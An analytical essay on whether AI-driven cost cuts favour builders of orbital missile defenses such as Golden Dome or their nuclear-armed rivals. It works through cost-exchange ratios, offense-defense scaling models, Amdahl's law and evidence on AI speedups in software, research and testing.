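# Whether AI Speeds Up Missile Countermeasures as Much as Orbital Missile Defenses

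## Orbital missile defense and the ways around it

An orbital missile defense is a fleet of satellites meant to destroy nuclear-armed missiles in flight. Most proposals rely on space-based interceptors, which are satellites that each carry a small rocket. On command, the rocket leaves orbit and rams the missile or its warhead. The United States planned such a system, Brilliant Pebbles, under the Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, but never built it. Scoles (2026) reports in *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* that no such system is operational yet.

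The long-standing objection to orbital missile defense is its cost, since it requires thousands of satellites. Advanced AI might weaken that objection. In a June 2026 AI Frontiers article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. By his argument, states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough to keep a credible deterrent.

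But the other side can use AI too. Call the state that builds the shield the builder, and the nuclear-armed state that wants its missiles to keep getting through the rival. If AI divides the prices of an interceptor satellite and a decoy by ten, both sides save money, but the cost-exchange ratio (what the builder must spend to cancel one unit of the rival's spending) stays the same. To improve that ratio, the builder needs a larger AI speedup factor (the number by which AI divides the cost or time of a task) than the rival. It might have one because AI can reduce the cost of satellites more easily than that of decoys, or because the builder has better AI. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the other.

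### One missile in flight

Take a missile fired at a city 10,000 kilometers away. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, puts the whole flight at about 35 minutes.

A missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes of flight, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by an American Physical Society panel. During this boost phase, the defender has one large target instead of many small ones, and sensors in orbit can detect its bright exhaust plume.

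Sensor satellites then have to spot the plume quickly and track it long enough to estimate where the missile is going, so that the defense can choose an interceptor and fire it. The delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's is called the release time, and every second of it leaves one second less of the missile's burn time in which to reach it. The interceptor has to hit a target that is still accelerating and may be swerving. The plume shows only roughly where the missile's body is, so the interceptor also needs fuel and thrust in reserve for the last few seconds. Wright notes that even a direct hit on the booster probably leaves the warhead intact, in which case it falls short of its target but could still explode where it lands.

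Orbits make all this harder because a satellite in low orbit soon moves past a launch site, so the builder needs a series of satellites following it around the planet. At any moment, most of the fleet is too far from the launch site to help. This is why the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed a fleet of about 7,800 satellites to counter ten missiles launched almost together.

A missile releases its warheads and decoys during a brief interval after burnout. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US defense contractor, has proposed a constellation that would intercept missiles in this "ascent phase" as well as in boost. But the interval can be very short. A Defense Science Board report that Wright cites showed that the dozen US and foreign missiles it examined can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout. After burnout, the warheads already have the speed they need to reach the target country,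 so hitting the small stage that carries them may only spoil their aim.

The midcourse phase is the warhead's long coast through space, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the builder time to respond, and the defense can compute the warhead's path because only gravity acts on it. But with no air to slow light objects down, spent stages, scraps of insulation and deliberate decoys travel along with the warhead in what missile engineers call the threat cloud. Picking out the warhead is called discrimination, and a 2012 review by the US National Academies, which the American Physical Society panel quotes, concluded that no practical missile defense can avoid it. The rival can also explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disrupt the radars and infrared sensors used for discrimination.

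The terminal phase begins when the warhead reenters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and it lasts about a minute. Drag helps defenders distinguish the warhead from light decoys by stripping the decoys away, but this happens only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. Only very fast interceptors based close to the target can work in the terminal phase, and each site can protect only a small area, such as a city or a military base.

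The one system the United States has deployed to defend its mainland against intercontinental missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense in Alaska and California, intercepts them in the middle phase of flight. The American Physical Society panel judged the capabilities of current US systems low and likely to stay low for 15 years. That judgment assumed an easy attack of one North Korean missile, or ten in quick succession, with no maneuvering warheads and at most one warhead per missile. Russia and China are capable of much more. However, the panel's forecast also assumed ordinary engineering progress, so a large AI speedup could make it wrong.

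### What the rival can do

The simplest response is to launch more missiles at the same time. Only a few interceptors are within reach of any one region at a given time, so a salvo from that region can exhaust them while the rest of the constellation is out of range. Wright points out that the salvo could include cheap boosters without nuclear warheads, which the defense could not distinguish from nuclear-armed missiles before it had to commit its interceptors.

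A rival can also shorten the burn. Russian and American solid-fuel missiles already burn out in about three minutes, and North Korea's Hwasong-18 appears to take slightly less. Wright cites Defense Department studies showing that designers could get a long-range missile's burn under one minute. If the release time is 45 seconds, an interceptor has 135 seconds to reach a missile that burns for three minutes, but only 15 seconds to reach one that burns for one minute.

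Decoys are mainly a midcourse countermeasure. In a vacuum, a light decoy keeps pace with a heavy warhead, so a missile can carry many decoys for the weight of one warhead. Wright calls the midcourse countermeasure problem unsolved despite decades of work, whether interceptors are based on the ground or in space.

Midcourse defense also relies on warheads following a predictable path. If a warhead or glide vehicle changes course in flight, the defense cannot intercept it at a point calculated from its launch. North Korea has tested maneuvering warheads on medium-range missiles. Russia has announced hypersonic gliders, and China reportedly tested one in 2021 that first entered an orbital trajectory. Missiles can also maneuver during boost, which forces the interceptor to use its maneuvering fuel on course corrections.

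Finally, the rival can attack the satellites. Interceptors have to orbit low to reach a missile in time, which puts them within range of small, inexpensive rockets fired from the ground. The rival only needs to open a hole in the constellation over its own launch sites for a few minutes. Local jamming might also work, because the interceptors depend on radio links with their sensors and with one another.

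Some weapons avoid orbital interceptors altogether, for example by traveling underwater. The American Physical Society panel lists Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, among the systems that President Vladimir Putin has announced in response to US missile defenses.

### Second-strike capability, and what a shield does to it

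A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. When two states both have it, neither can gain by attacking first, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction.

Retaliation does not require a large arsenal. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives the example of Britain and France, which have sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defenses and have not tried to match the largest nuclear powers. The number of warheads a country needs for deterrence depends on how many the other side can stop, so a better shield around Moscow would leave Britain and France with too few, even with all their missiles intact.

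Whether missiles can get past orbital defenses matters greatly for the politics of AI. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states' ability to impose their preferences on weaker ones. A state that escaped this check would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale uses a narrower military definition of the term, the ability to disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

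The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes three ways a state might avoid retaliation. The state might find and destroy the enemy's weapons or chain of command before the enemy can launch. It might build defenses that stop the retaliation. Or it might escalate in steps so small that the other side never decides to launch. The first two work well together, which makes even an imperfect defense dangerous.

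A shield with fixed capacity is more effective after a first strike. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival has 300 single-warhead missiles and the shield can stop 20 launched at about the same time. If the rival fires everything, 280 get through, and the shield makes little practical difference. If the shield's builder strikes first and destroys 270 missiles, the shield can stop 20 of the remaining 30, and only ten get through. The first strike cuts the rival's force by a factor of ten but the number of arriving warheads by a factor of 28, because the shield can now stop most of the missiles that are left. With their command links broken, the surviving missiles might also launch at scattered times, which would make them easier to stop than a salvo. The American Physical Society panel mentions that people may value even a limited defense for facilitating a preemptive attack, but it leaves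 the point outside its study.

Ten warheads could still hit ten cities. The panel estimates that a single warhead over a major city could kill a million people, and it therefore holds that a defense gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect. Whether a government would ever accept losing ten cities depends on that government, not on engineering. The rival could also launch on warning, before the first strike lands, and the shield would then face all 300 missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also includes weapons that arrive by land or sea, such as smuggled bombs and coastal torpedoes, in what a full defense would have to stop.

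The shield protects nobody until it is nearly complete, but the panel observes that it affects the arms race immediately. Rivals see the launches and start on countermeasures. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized this danger when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which permitted only limited defenses. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Major weapons systems take a decade or more to develop and deploy, so planners on both sides guess 20 years ahead and tend to assume the worst. AI might shorten that development and deployment time for both the shield's builder and its rivals.

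### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is the country closest to building an orbital missile defense. Its Golden Dome program began with an executive order from President Donald Trump in January 2025, which called for a defense against missile attack by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries." The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* explains that this broke with a long bipartisan consensus, under which the United States sized its defenses for a small attack by a state such as North Korea and relied on deterrence against Russia and China.

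The program's working aims are narrower. Its head, General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, said on September 17 that it was giving priority to defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack," according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (October 2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. A first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems, and a second, due by 2035, would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (November 19, 2026) gives the same two dates, with initial capability by the summer of 2028.

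The official price is $185 billion, which Guetlein said in March would cover the next ten years; Trump had first promised $175 billion. The CBO's estimate for a system that would carry out the executive order is several times higher. Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* quotes Guetlein's reply to outside estimates: "they're not estimating what I'm building." Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, similarly concluded from the gap that the administration is not building what the order described. The aims that Guetlein announced in September support both statements. Golden Dome as it stands could not stop a full Russian or Chinese salvo, but it is relevant to the argument about AI because it shows what missile defense costs without a large speedup.

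Space-based interceptors remain at the prototype stage. Twelve contractors have passed the first of four milestones in a prize competition, with ground tests that sent data from sensors to interceptors and ran spacecraft propulsion systems. Flight tests begin in 2027. The Arms Control Association reports that the prizes total about $3.2 billion, including $126 million for each team that passes the second milestone and another $40 million for the first to do so. Production contracts would come later, if at all. Guetlein told lawmakers in April that if the Pentagon could not make boost-phase interceptors affordable, "we will not go into production."

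Golden Dome's funding for 2027 is unsettled. The Pentagon asked for only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a one-time spending bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that the reconciliation money was unlikely to come through. In mid-November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee released a bill that would instead put $9.4 billion for Golden Dome into the regular budget, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. Adding the $398 million would bring the total to about $9.8 billion, a little over half the request. The committee also demanded an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DefenseScoop reports. The program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that week that the delay in Congress did not worry her because the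 program was running on money from 2025, but Guetlein had warned in August that the uncertainty put Golden Dome at risk.

On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the annual defense authorization bill, which sets policy but provides no funds. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the bill requires an independent estimate of the space-based interceptors' lifetime cost. It also bars the Secretary of Defense from awarding a full-rate production contract until the armed services committees receive certain information about the interceptors.

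## How cheaper weapons on both sides change the cost of the race

### Nitze's test

The cost-exchange ratio comes from the Cold War debate over missile defense. Its best-known use is a test that Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, set for the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1985. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records a speech Nitze gave in Philadelphia on February 20 of that year, in which he looked forward to a time when the superpowers would cut their nuclear arsenals deeply and rely more on non-nuclear defenses. Soviet officials were arguing that American missile defenses would instead force them to build more missiles.

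Nitze responded by attaching conditions to the shield, which Costlow (2022) recounts in *A Curious Criterion*. It had to be effective, able to survive an attack, and "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that extra defense had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add offense. In 1986 Nitze widened the comparison to include countermeasures as well as extra missiles. The test counts only the cost of the next step, not what each side has already spent.

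People disagreed about whether the Strategic Defense Initiative could pass Nitze's cost test. Nitze later wrote that American technology of the time could not, though a breakthrough might have given negotiators leverage. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued in 1985 that the ratio of defense costs to countermeasure costs was no longer a sound reason to oppose the program, because technology and costs change. It also cited a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the shield, which would put the ratio between 50 and 100.

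Costlow, a former Pentagon official, thinks the test has too much influence. He points out that the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion and that Russia or China could surely sink it with something cheaper, yet nobody treats that as a sufficient reason not to build carriers. He would consider a shield that could stop 200 missiles even if it cost more than the missiles. He also notes that the test assumes that a rival knows the true cost ratio and has the money and the will to respond.

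This is a good argument about whether a shield is worth buying, but it is weaker when applied to an arms race between nuclear powers. A builder can accept a ratio of 3 if it is willing to spend more than three times as much as its rival. But a state that hopes to coerce a nuclear-armed rival gives that rival a strong reason to spend more. General Guetlein's condition that Golden Dome's space-based interceptors be affordable is a different test, because a system could fit the Pentagon's budget and still cost more than the missiles needed to defeat it.

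### The ratio with two speedup factors

The ratio can be written as

E = k × (interceptor cost) / (missile cost)

where k is the number of interceptors the builder must add for each missile the rival adds. If E is above 1, the rival pays less to add a missile than the builder pays to cancel it.

For orbital interceptors, k is large because most of them are out of reach of a given launch site at any moment. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) sizes its constellations using the absentee ratio, which is the number of interceptors in the whole fleet divided by the number that can reach the missile. If one interceptor in 500 is within reach, each extra missile in a salvo requires 500 extra interceptors, or 1,000 to allow two shots at it. Stein and colleagues also expect about a fifth of the interceptors to fall out of orbit or fail each year, so after five years the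 builder has paid for the constellation twice.

The Congressional Budget Office's figure of 7,800 satellites for ten missiles gives a k of 780 satellites per missile. That ratio applies to missiles launched together from one region. A missile added on the other side of the world might need no new interceptors, because different satellites are passing over it. To keep k high, the rival has to fire its missiles at once and base them close together, which makes them easier to destroy on the ground.

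A wrong assumption about k can determine whether a system passes Nitze's test. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin against the SS-18, a large Soviet missile, and proposed a trial constellation of 100 interceptors for $1 billion. They allowed about 600 seconds from launch to the release of the last warhead. But Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds, and they note that an interceptor arriving at second 595 would come after the missile had released nine of its ten warheads. An interceptor that flies at 6 kilometers per second and leaves 30 seconds after the missile can travel about 3,400 kilometers by second 600, but only 1,400 by second 264. With the shorter reach it covers about a sixth of the area, so k rises roughly sixfold.

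Now suppose AI divides the cost of an interceptor by a_B for the builder and the cost of a missile by a_R for the rival. The new ratio is

E × a_R / a_B

If AI makes both sides' weapons cheaper by the same factor, the cost ratio stays at its original value, E. To push the ratio below 1, the builder's factor has to be more than E times the rival's. If E is 10 and AI makes the rival's missiles three times cheaper, the builder needs interceptors more than thirty times cheaper.

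This version of the formula holds k fixed, but AI might lower k by shortening the release time, and the rival might raise it with faster-burning missiles. Equally good AI on both sides also doesn't guarantee equal speedup factors, because each factor is an average over everything in the price. Pimpale puts the silo for an American ground-based interceptor at about $21 million and expects AI to save little of that, because most of it goes to manual labor and materials. Suppose a rival's new missile costs $10 million and its silo another $20 million. If AI cuts the missile's cost from $10 million to $1 million, the total falls from $30 million to $21 million, a speedup factor of only 1.4. Satellites need no silos, and the rival can avoid building new ones by putting decoys on missiles it already has.

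### Pimpale's argument that AI could invert the ratio

Pimpale's AI Frontiers article uses an example to show how a lead in AI could turn the ratio in the builder's favor. An interceptor initially costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, so each dollar spent on offense forces ten dollars of spending on defense. If AI automates most of the work of designing, integrating and producing the interceptor, its price might fall to $100,000. With missiles still at $1 million, the builder would then spend ten cents to counter each dollar spent on offense. The example sets k at 1, and the table shows how the result changes with the two speedup factors.

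| Case | Builder's factor | Rival's factor | Interceptor | Missile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | $10 million | $1 million | 10 |
| Pimpale's example | 100 | 1 | $100,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| Tenfold cut, builder only | 10 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Tenfold for the builder, threefold for the rival | 10 | 3 | $1 million | $333,000 | 3 |
| Tenfold cut on both sides | 10 | 10 | $1 million | $100,000 | 10 |

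The drop from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. That would lower the interceptor's cost to $1 million and the cost ratio to 1. This would be a large change from today, but it would equalize the two sides' costs without reversing which is higher.

The example also gives the rival no speedup because it lacks the AI advantage. This might be nearly true of Russia, which Pimpale expects to rely on openly available models several years behind the best. But it describes China poorly, because in the scenario of his longer essay, the United States and China both already use AI agents throughout their military supply chains, and the only difference is that one country's agents are better.

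Setting k at 1 matters even more. In the longer essay, Pimpale guesses that an AI-assisted builder could make an orbital interceptor for $50,000 to $200,000 and launch it for about $100,000, so that 100,000 interceptors would cost around $20 billion. But he supposes that each extra missile in a salvo might require 10,000 more interceptors, a k of 10,000. At $200,000 per interceptor in orbit, the builder would spend $2 billion to counter one more missile. If that missile costs the rival $1 million, the ratio of the builder's cost to the rival's is 2,000. With the Congressional Budget Office's k of 780, it is still 156. The builder therefore spends far more than the rival even though each interceptor is much cheaper than a missile. Even if each missile cost the rival $100 million, the ratio would be 20 with Pimpale's k and about 1.6 with the CBO's.

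Pimpale replies that the shield only has to stop the few dozen missiles left after a first strike. If one missile in ten survives the strike, the rival has to buy ten to keep one. That divides the cost ratio by ten, although the shield's builder must now pay for the strike weapons too. A submarine that escapes the strike is the difficult case because it can still fire a salvo from one spot, at about one missile a minute.

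He also expects the ratio to keep getting worse for the side with weaker AI. He says past arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive, but a state with better AI can continue at a cost that hurts its rival more. The ratio will keep getting worse only if the gap between the two speedup factors keeps widening. If the rival copies the builder's methods or gets comparable AI a few years later, the ratio moves back toward its starting value.

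### When both sides build more

Cheaper weapons usually mean more weapons, and larger numbers can change the outcome even if the cost-exchange ratio stays the same. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines this effect. Some older definitions of the offense-defense balance imply a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of offense just overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead let the result depend on how much both sides invest.

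In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, a program might have ten unknown flaws. The attacker and the defender each find some at random, and the defender patches the ones it finds. The attacker is left with an average of 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten.

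The same thing happens along a border. Small armies leave gaps for an attacker to break through, but with enough troops the defender can hold the whole line. This requires saturation, meaning the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, and it requires that each fully covered point holds.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense can reach saturation. They consider a warship that protects itself with surface-to-air missiles, and use a simple model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress:

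expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors, which the defender divides evenly among them. P is the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship. If A and D grow in proportion, the expected number of hits grows in proportion too. An unlimited supply of interceptors might in principle form a wall around the ship, but Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the interceptors to get in one another's way first. They think missile defense probably favors the attacker more and more as numbers rise. They find such a wall more plausible for drone swarms, because a defensive drone can hover and attack several targets in turn. An orbital interceptor can't hover or attack more than one target.

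To apply the model to nuclear missiles, suppose a rival launches eight, each with one warhead that always works. The builder has 24 interceptors within reach, each with an independent 50 percent chance of a hit. Every missile faces three interceptors and has a one-in-eight chance of getting through, so on average one warhead arrives.

If AI makes both weapons eight times cheaper while budgets stay the same, the rival can launch 64 missiles against 192 interceptors. There are still three interceptors per missile, and one missile in eight still gets through on average, so eight warheads arrive instead of one. The chance that none arrives falls from 34 percent to about 0.02 percent.

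A builder that wants to protect its cities cares about the number of warheads that arrive, not the fraction. To get back to an average of one arriving warhead, it needs six interceptors per missile, or 384, twice what its budget buys. It could afford that many only if its interceptors became sixteen times cheaper while the rival's missiles became eight times cheaper. If the rival multiplied its force by eight again, the builder would need nine interceptors per missile. These figures count only interceptors within reach, and the whole constellation would be larger by the absentee ratio.

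Some of the model's assumptions favor the builder, such as the assumption that interceptors miss independently. A single software fault, or a wrong guess about how a new missile behaves, could make many interceptors miss together, and extra shots would then help much less than the formula implies. The model also allows only one volley, which works against the builder, because a builder with time to see which missiles survived could save its remaining interceptors for those. There is time for this in midcourse, but rarely during boost. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not usually change the scaling, though they have not explored the question in depth.

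The model also assumes that every target is a real warhead. If each of the original eight missiles releases seven decoys that a midcourse defense cannot tell from the warhead, the 24 interceptors face 64 objects. Most of the objects draw no shot, and on average 6.5 of the eight warheads arrive. The builder would again need 192 interceptors to put three on every object. The rival has forced this increase with 56 decoys, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that decoys are often much cheaper to add than interceptors. The denominator of the cost-exchange ratio should therefore be the price of whatever the rival can add most cheaply, which fits Nitze's 1986 wording. Boost-phase interceptors avoid these decoys if they arrive in time, though they would still face the cheap boosters without warheads that Wright describes.

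If the rival's force cannot grow, the result reverses. Suppose a shortage of fissile material keeps the rival at eight warheads, and it has no decoys. With 192 interceptors, the builder can aim 24 at each missile, and the expected number of warheads that get through drops below one-millionth.

Existing arsenals produce a milder version of this effect, because AI can make new missiles cheaper but doesn't add to the ones already in silos. A rival with 300 missiles that adds ten a year could add 80 a year after an eightfold price cut. After one year it would have 380 missiles instead of 310, about a quarter more. With the same price cut, a builder starting from nothing would have eight times as many interceptors as it otherwise would. Equal speedups would therefore help the builder at first, but the advantage would fade as new missiles came to outnumber old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's border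 and software models show the reverse order.

AI may make each weapon better as well as cheaper. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish growth in numbers from the arrival of new capabilities, which is harder to predict, and they allow that AI's greatest impact might come from a capability nobody has foreseen. Even a modest improvement in quality can outweigh a large change in quantity. With 64 missiles and 192 interceptors, raising each interceptor's chance of a hit from 50 to 75 percent brings the average number of arriving warheads from eight back down to one, with no extra interceptors. The rival can use AI to lower that chance again, with better decoys or maneuvering warheads.

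## Which steps of weapons development AI can speed up

The two speedup factors in the cost ratio are averages over whole weapons programs, and AI helps with some parts of a program far more than others. Engineers research and design a weapon, write software for it and its control network, and test its parts and then the whole. Factories build it in quantity, rockets launch it if it belongs in orbit, and someone certifies to the government that it works. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. The builder and the rival both need both kinds of work, but in different proportions.

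### Software

The clearest measurements so far concern software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

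*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and, on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers, up to 27 hours by November 2026. If the doubling continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the fall of 2028.

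Failing half the time matters less in software than in other work. When a computer can check each attempt, a model can keep trying until it succeeds, which takes two tries on average. An engineer testing rocket motors, however, loses a motor with each failure.

The models did worse where nobody could check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which weapon concept to pursue is also a judgment that can't be checked automatically, and it may take years to find out that a choice was bad.

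Machine-checked proofs give a second measure of progress. Such a proof shows that a program has some property for every allowed input, and a computer checks each step. These proofs matter for an orbital shield because one bug could disable thousands of identical satellites at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first patching bugs. Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the volume of proof in its title. Experts had previously needed about 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's progress, because many of the new properties are narrow. One is that a test program built from a library can't crash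 with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

A proof is also only as reliable as the description of the world it assumes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and specification. An AI could prove that an interceptor's guidance code never crashes and always steers toward the object that matches its stored picture of a warhead, but somebody would still have to find out what the rival's warhead looks like.

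Software makes up a large part of any missile shield. Golden Dome's first large-scale tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). If the program is waiting for hardware, faster coding would do little to bring forward the orbital interceptors' first flights, due in 2027.

### Research and design

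METR has also estimated how much AI speeds up a complete research process. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic provided access to internal data, concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's own help probably accounts for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

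AI research is easy for AI to speed up because its experiments run on computers. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of that research, the same AI would probably do less for a program whose experiments use up rocket motors. But that doubling reflects 2026 models, while Pimpale's tenfold forecast is for the mid-2030s.

Pimpale bases his claims about engineering outside software on judgment, without measurements. He expects AI to speed up electrical design (circuit boards, chips and wiring) considerably, because AI companies are already training models for it. He calls automated hardware design "more speculative," because current models interpret images poorly and often make mistakes in physical reasoning. He attributes these weaknesses to a lack of training data, since people rarely write down what they know about everyday objects. He thinks AI companies will commission the missing data once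 it is profitable.

Pimpale's AI Frontiers article adds two pieces of evidence. The first is the 3D modeling that Anthropic showcased when it launched Claude Fable 5. A developer's demonstration can show that an AI model draws a plausible part, but an engine designer also needs to know whether the part survives heat and vibration. The second is a 2021 study by Edward Felten and co-authors, which gave aerospace manufacturing a score of 0.519 for exposure to AI, higher than about 70 percent of industries and close to real estate. The score supports Pimpale's claim that aerospace involves a lot of desk work, but it doesn't measure how much money AI would save.

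The Next Generation Interceptor, which Lockheed Martin is developing for the US ground-based system, shows how one physical component can hold up a program. The Pentagon asked for proposals in April 2020 and first hoped to field the weapon in 2028. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that motor problems delayed the interceptor by 18 months. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, now lists a flight test for 2029. Lockheed opened a factory for the interceptor in June 2026, and the second-stage motor passed a ground test firing in August. Better AI might have found the motor's fault sooner or suggested a better design, but Lockheed would still have had to build another motor and fire it.

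### Amdahl's law and the price of a rocket

A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can speed up, 1 − p is the share it can't speed up, s is how many times faster it makes the first share, and S is the speedup of the whole job. If AI does 90 percent of a job ten times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. If AI does that 90 percent instantly, the whole job goes ten times faster, which is the most that speeding up that share can achieve.

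Pimpale brings up the law when he discusses research. He writes that however capable AI becomes, at some point a development program can go no faster than people can run experiments and report the results. The formula also works for money, with p as a share of spending.

Pimpale takes his spending shares from the financial filings of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of their spending. Administration, which includes finance, legal work and sales, accounts for 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the cost of revenue, which is what the companies spend to build and deliver what they sell. It includes purchased parts, factory engineers, and the technicians who weld, assemble and launch rockets.

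If AI made all the research and administration free, the company with the higher production share would still pay 51 percent of its old costs, and the other would pay 31 percent. Their costs would fall by factors of 2 and 3.2. These figures overstate what AI could save, because some of the research money buys propellant, test facilities and hardware. The table shows what else would have to get cheaper.

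| What AI does to costs | Cost reduction if production is 51% of spending | Cost reduction if production is 31% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts research and administration tenfold | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Makes research and administration free | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| Also removes half of production costs | 3.9 times | 6.5 times |
| Also removes four-fifths of production costs | 9.8 times | 16 times |

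Even if research and administration were free, Pimpale's tenfold cut would therefore require AI to remove about 80 percent of production costs at one company and 68 percent at the other.

He replies that much of what a factory spends on purchases pays for engineering. His example is the star tracker, a camera that a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, though its sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand dollars together. Most of the rest pays for research and for the tests that qualify the device for space, and the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales. He adds that defense products carry extra costs for paperwork and for staff with security clearances, and that AI could cut these too.

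The reply is right about where the money goes, but it treats engineering and testing as one cost, and AI affects them differently. If a $100,000 star tracker contains $3,000 of parts and AI cuts all the other costs tenfold, the price falls to $12,700, nearly an eightfold reduction. But if half of those other costs pay for time on vibration tables and in vacuum chambers, which AI can't shorten, the price falls only to about $56,000, a 1.8-fold reduction. Pimpale doesn't say how the costs divide between engineering and testing, so we can't tell from this example how far component prices would fall.

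Mass production may also favor the rival, because a cut in development costs saves less per interceptor when the builder makes more of them. Suppose an orbital interceptor costs $10 billion to develop and $500,000 apiece to build. If the builder makes 1,000, each costs $10.5 million in total, and a tenfold cut in development costs lowers that to $1.5 million, one-seventh as much. If the builder makes 100,000, development adds only $100,000 to each, and the same cut lowers the total from $600,000 to $510,000.

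A builder that needs a huge constellation spreads its engineering costs over many units, so its savings from AI have to come mainly from production. For a rival that designs a new decoy for a few hundred missiles, engineering is probably most of the cost. The same AI could therefore speed up the rival's work by a larger factor than the builder's. Pimpale could answer that factories employ many engineers too, and that robots might eventually take over welding and assembly. His forecast doesn't rely on robots, though better ones would help the builder most, because it has the most hardware to make. They could also help prepare launches, but each launch would still need a rocket, propellant and a pad.

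### Twenty intercept tests in 24 years

Testing is the step of weapons development that AI can speed up least. The United States has tried to hit a target with its ground-based interceptor 20 times since October 1999, less than once a year. The American Physical Society panel counts 11 hits and puts the cost of a test at $200 million to $300 million.

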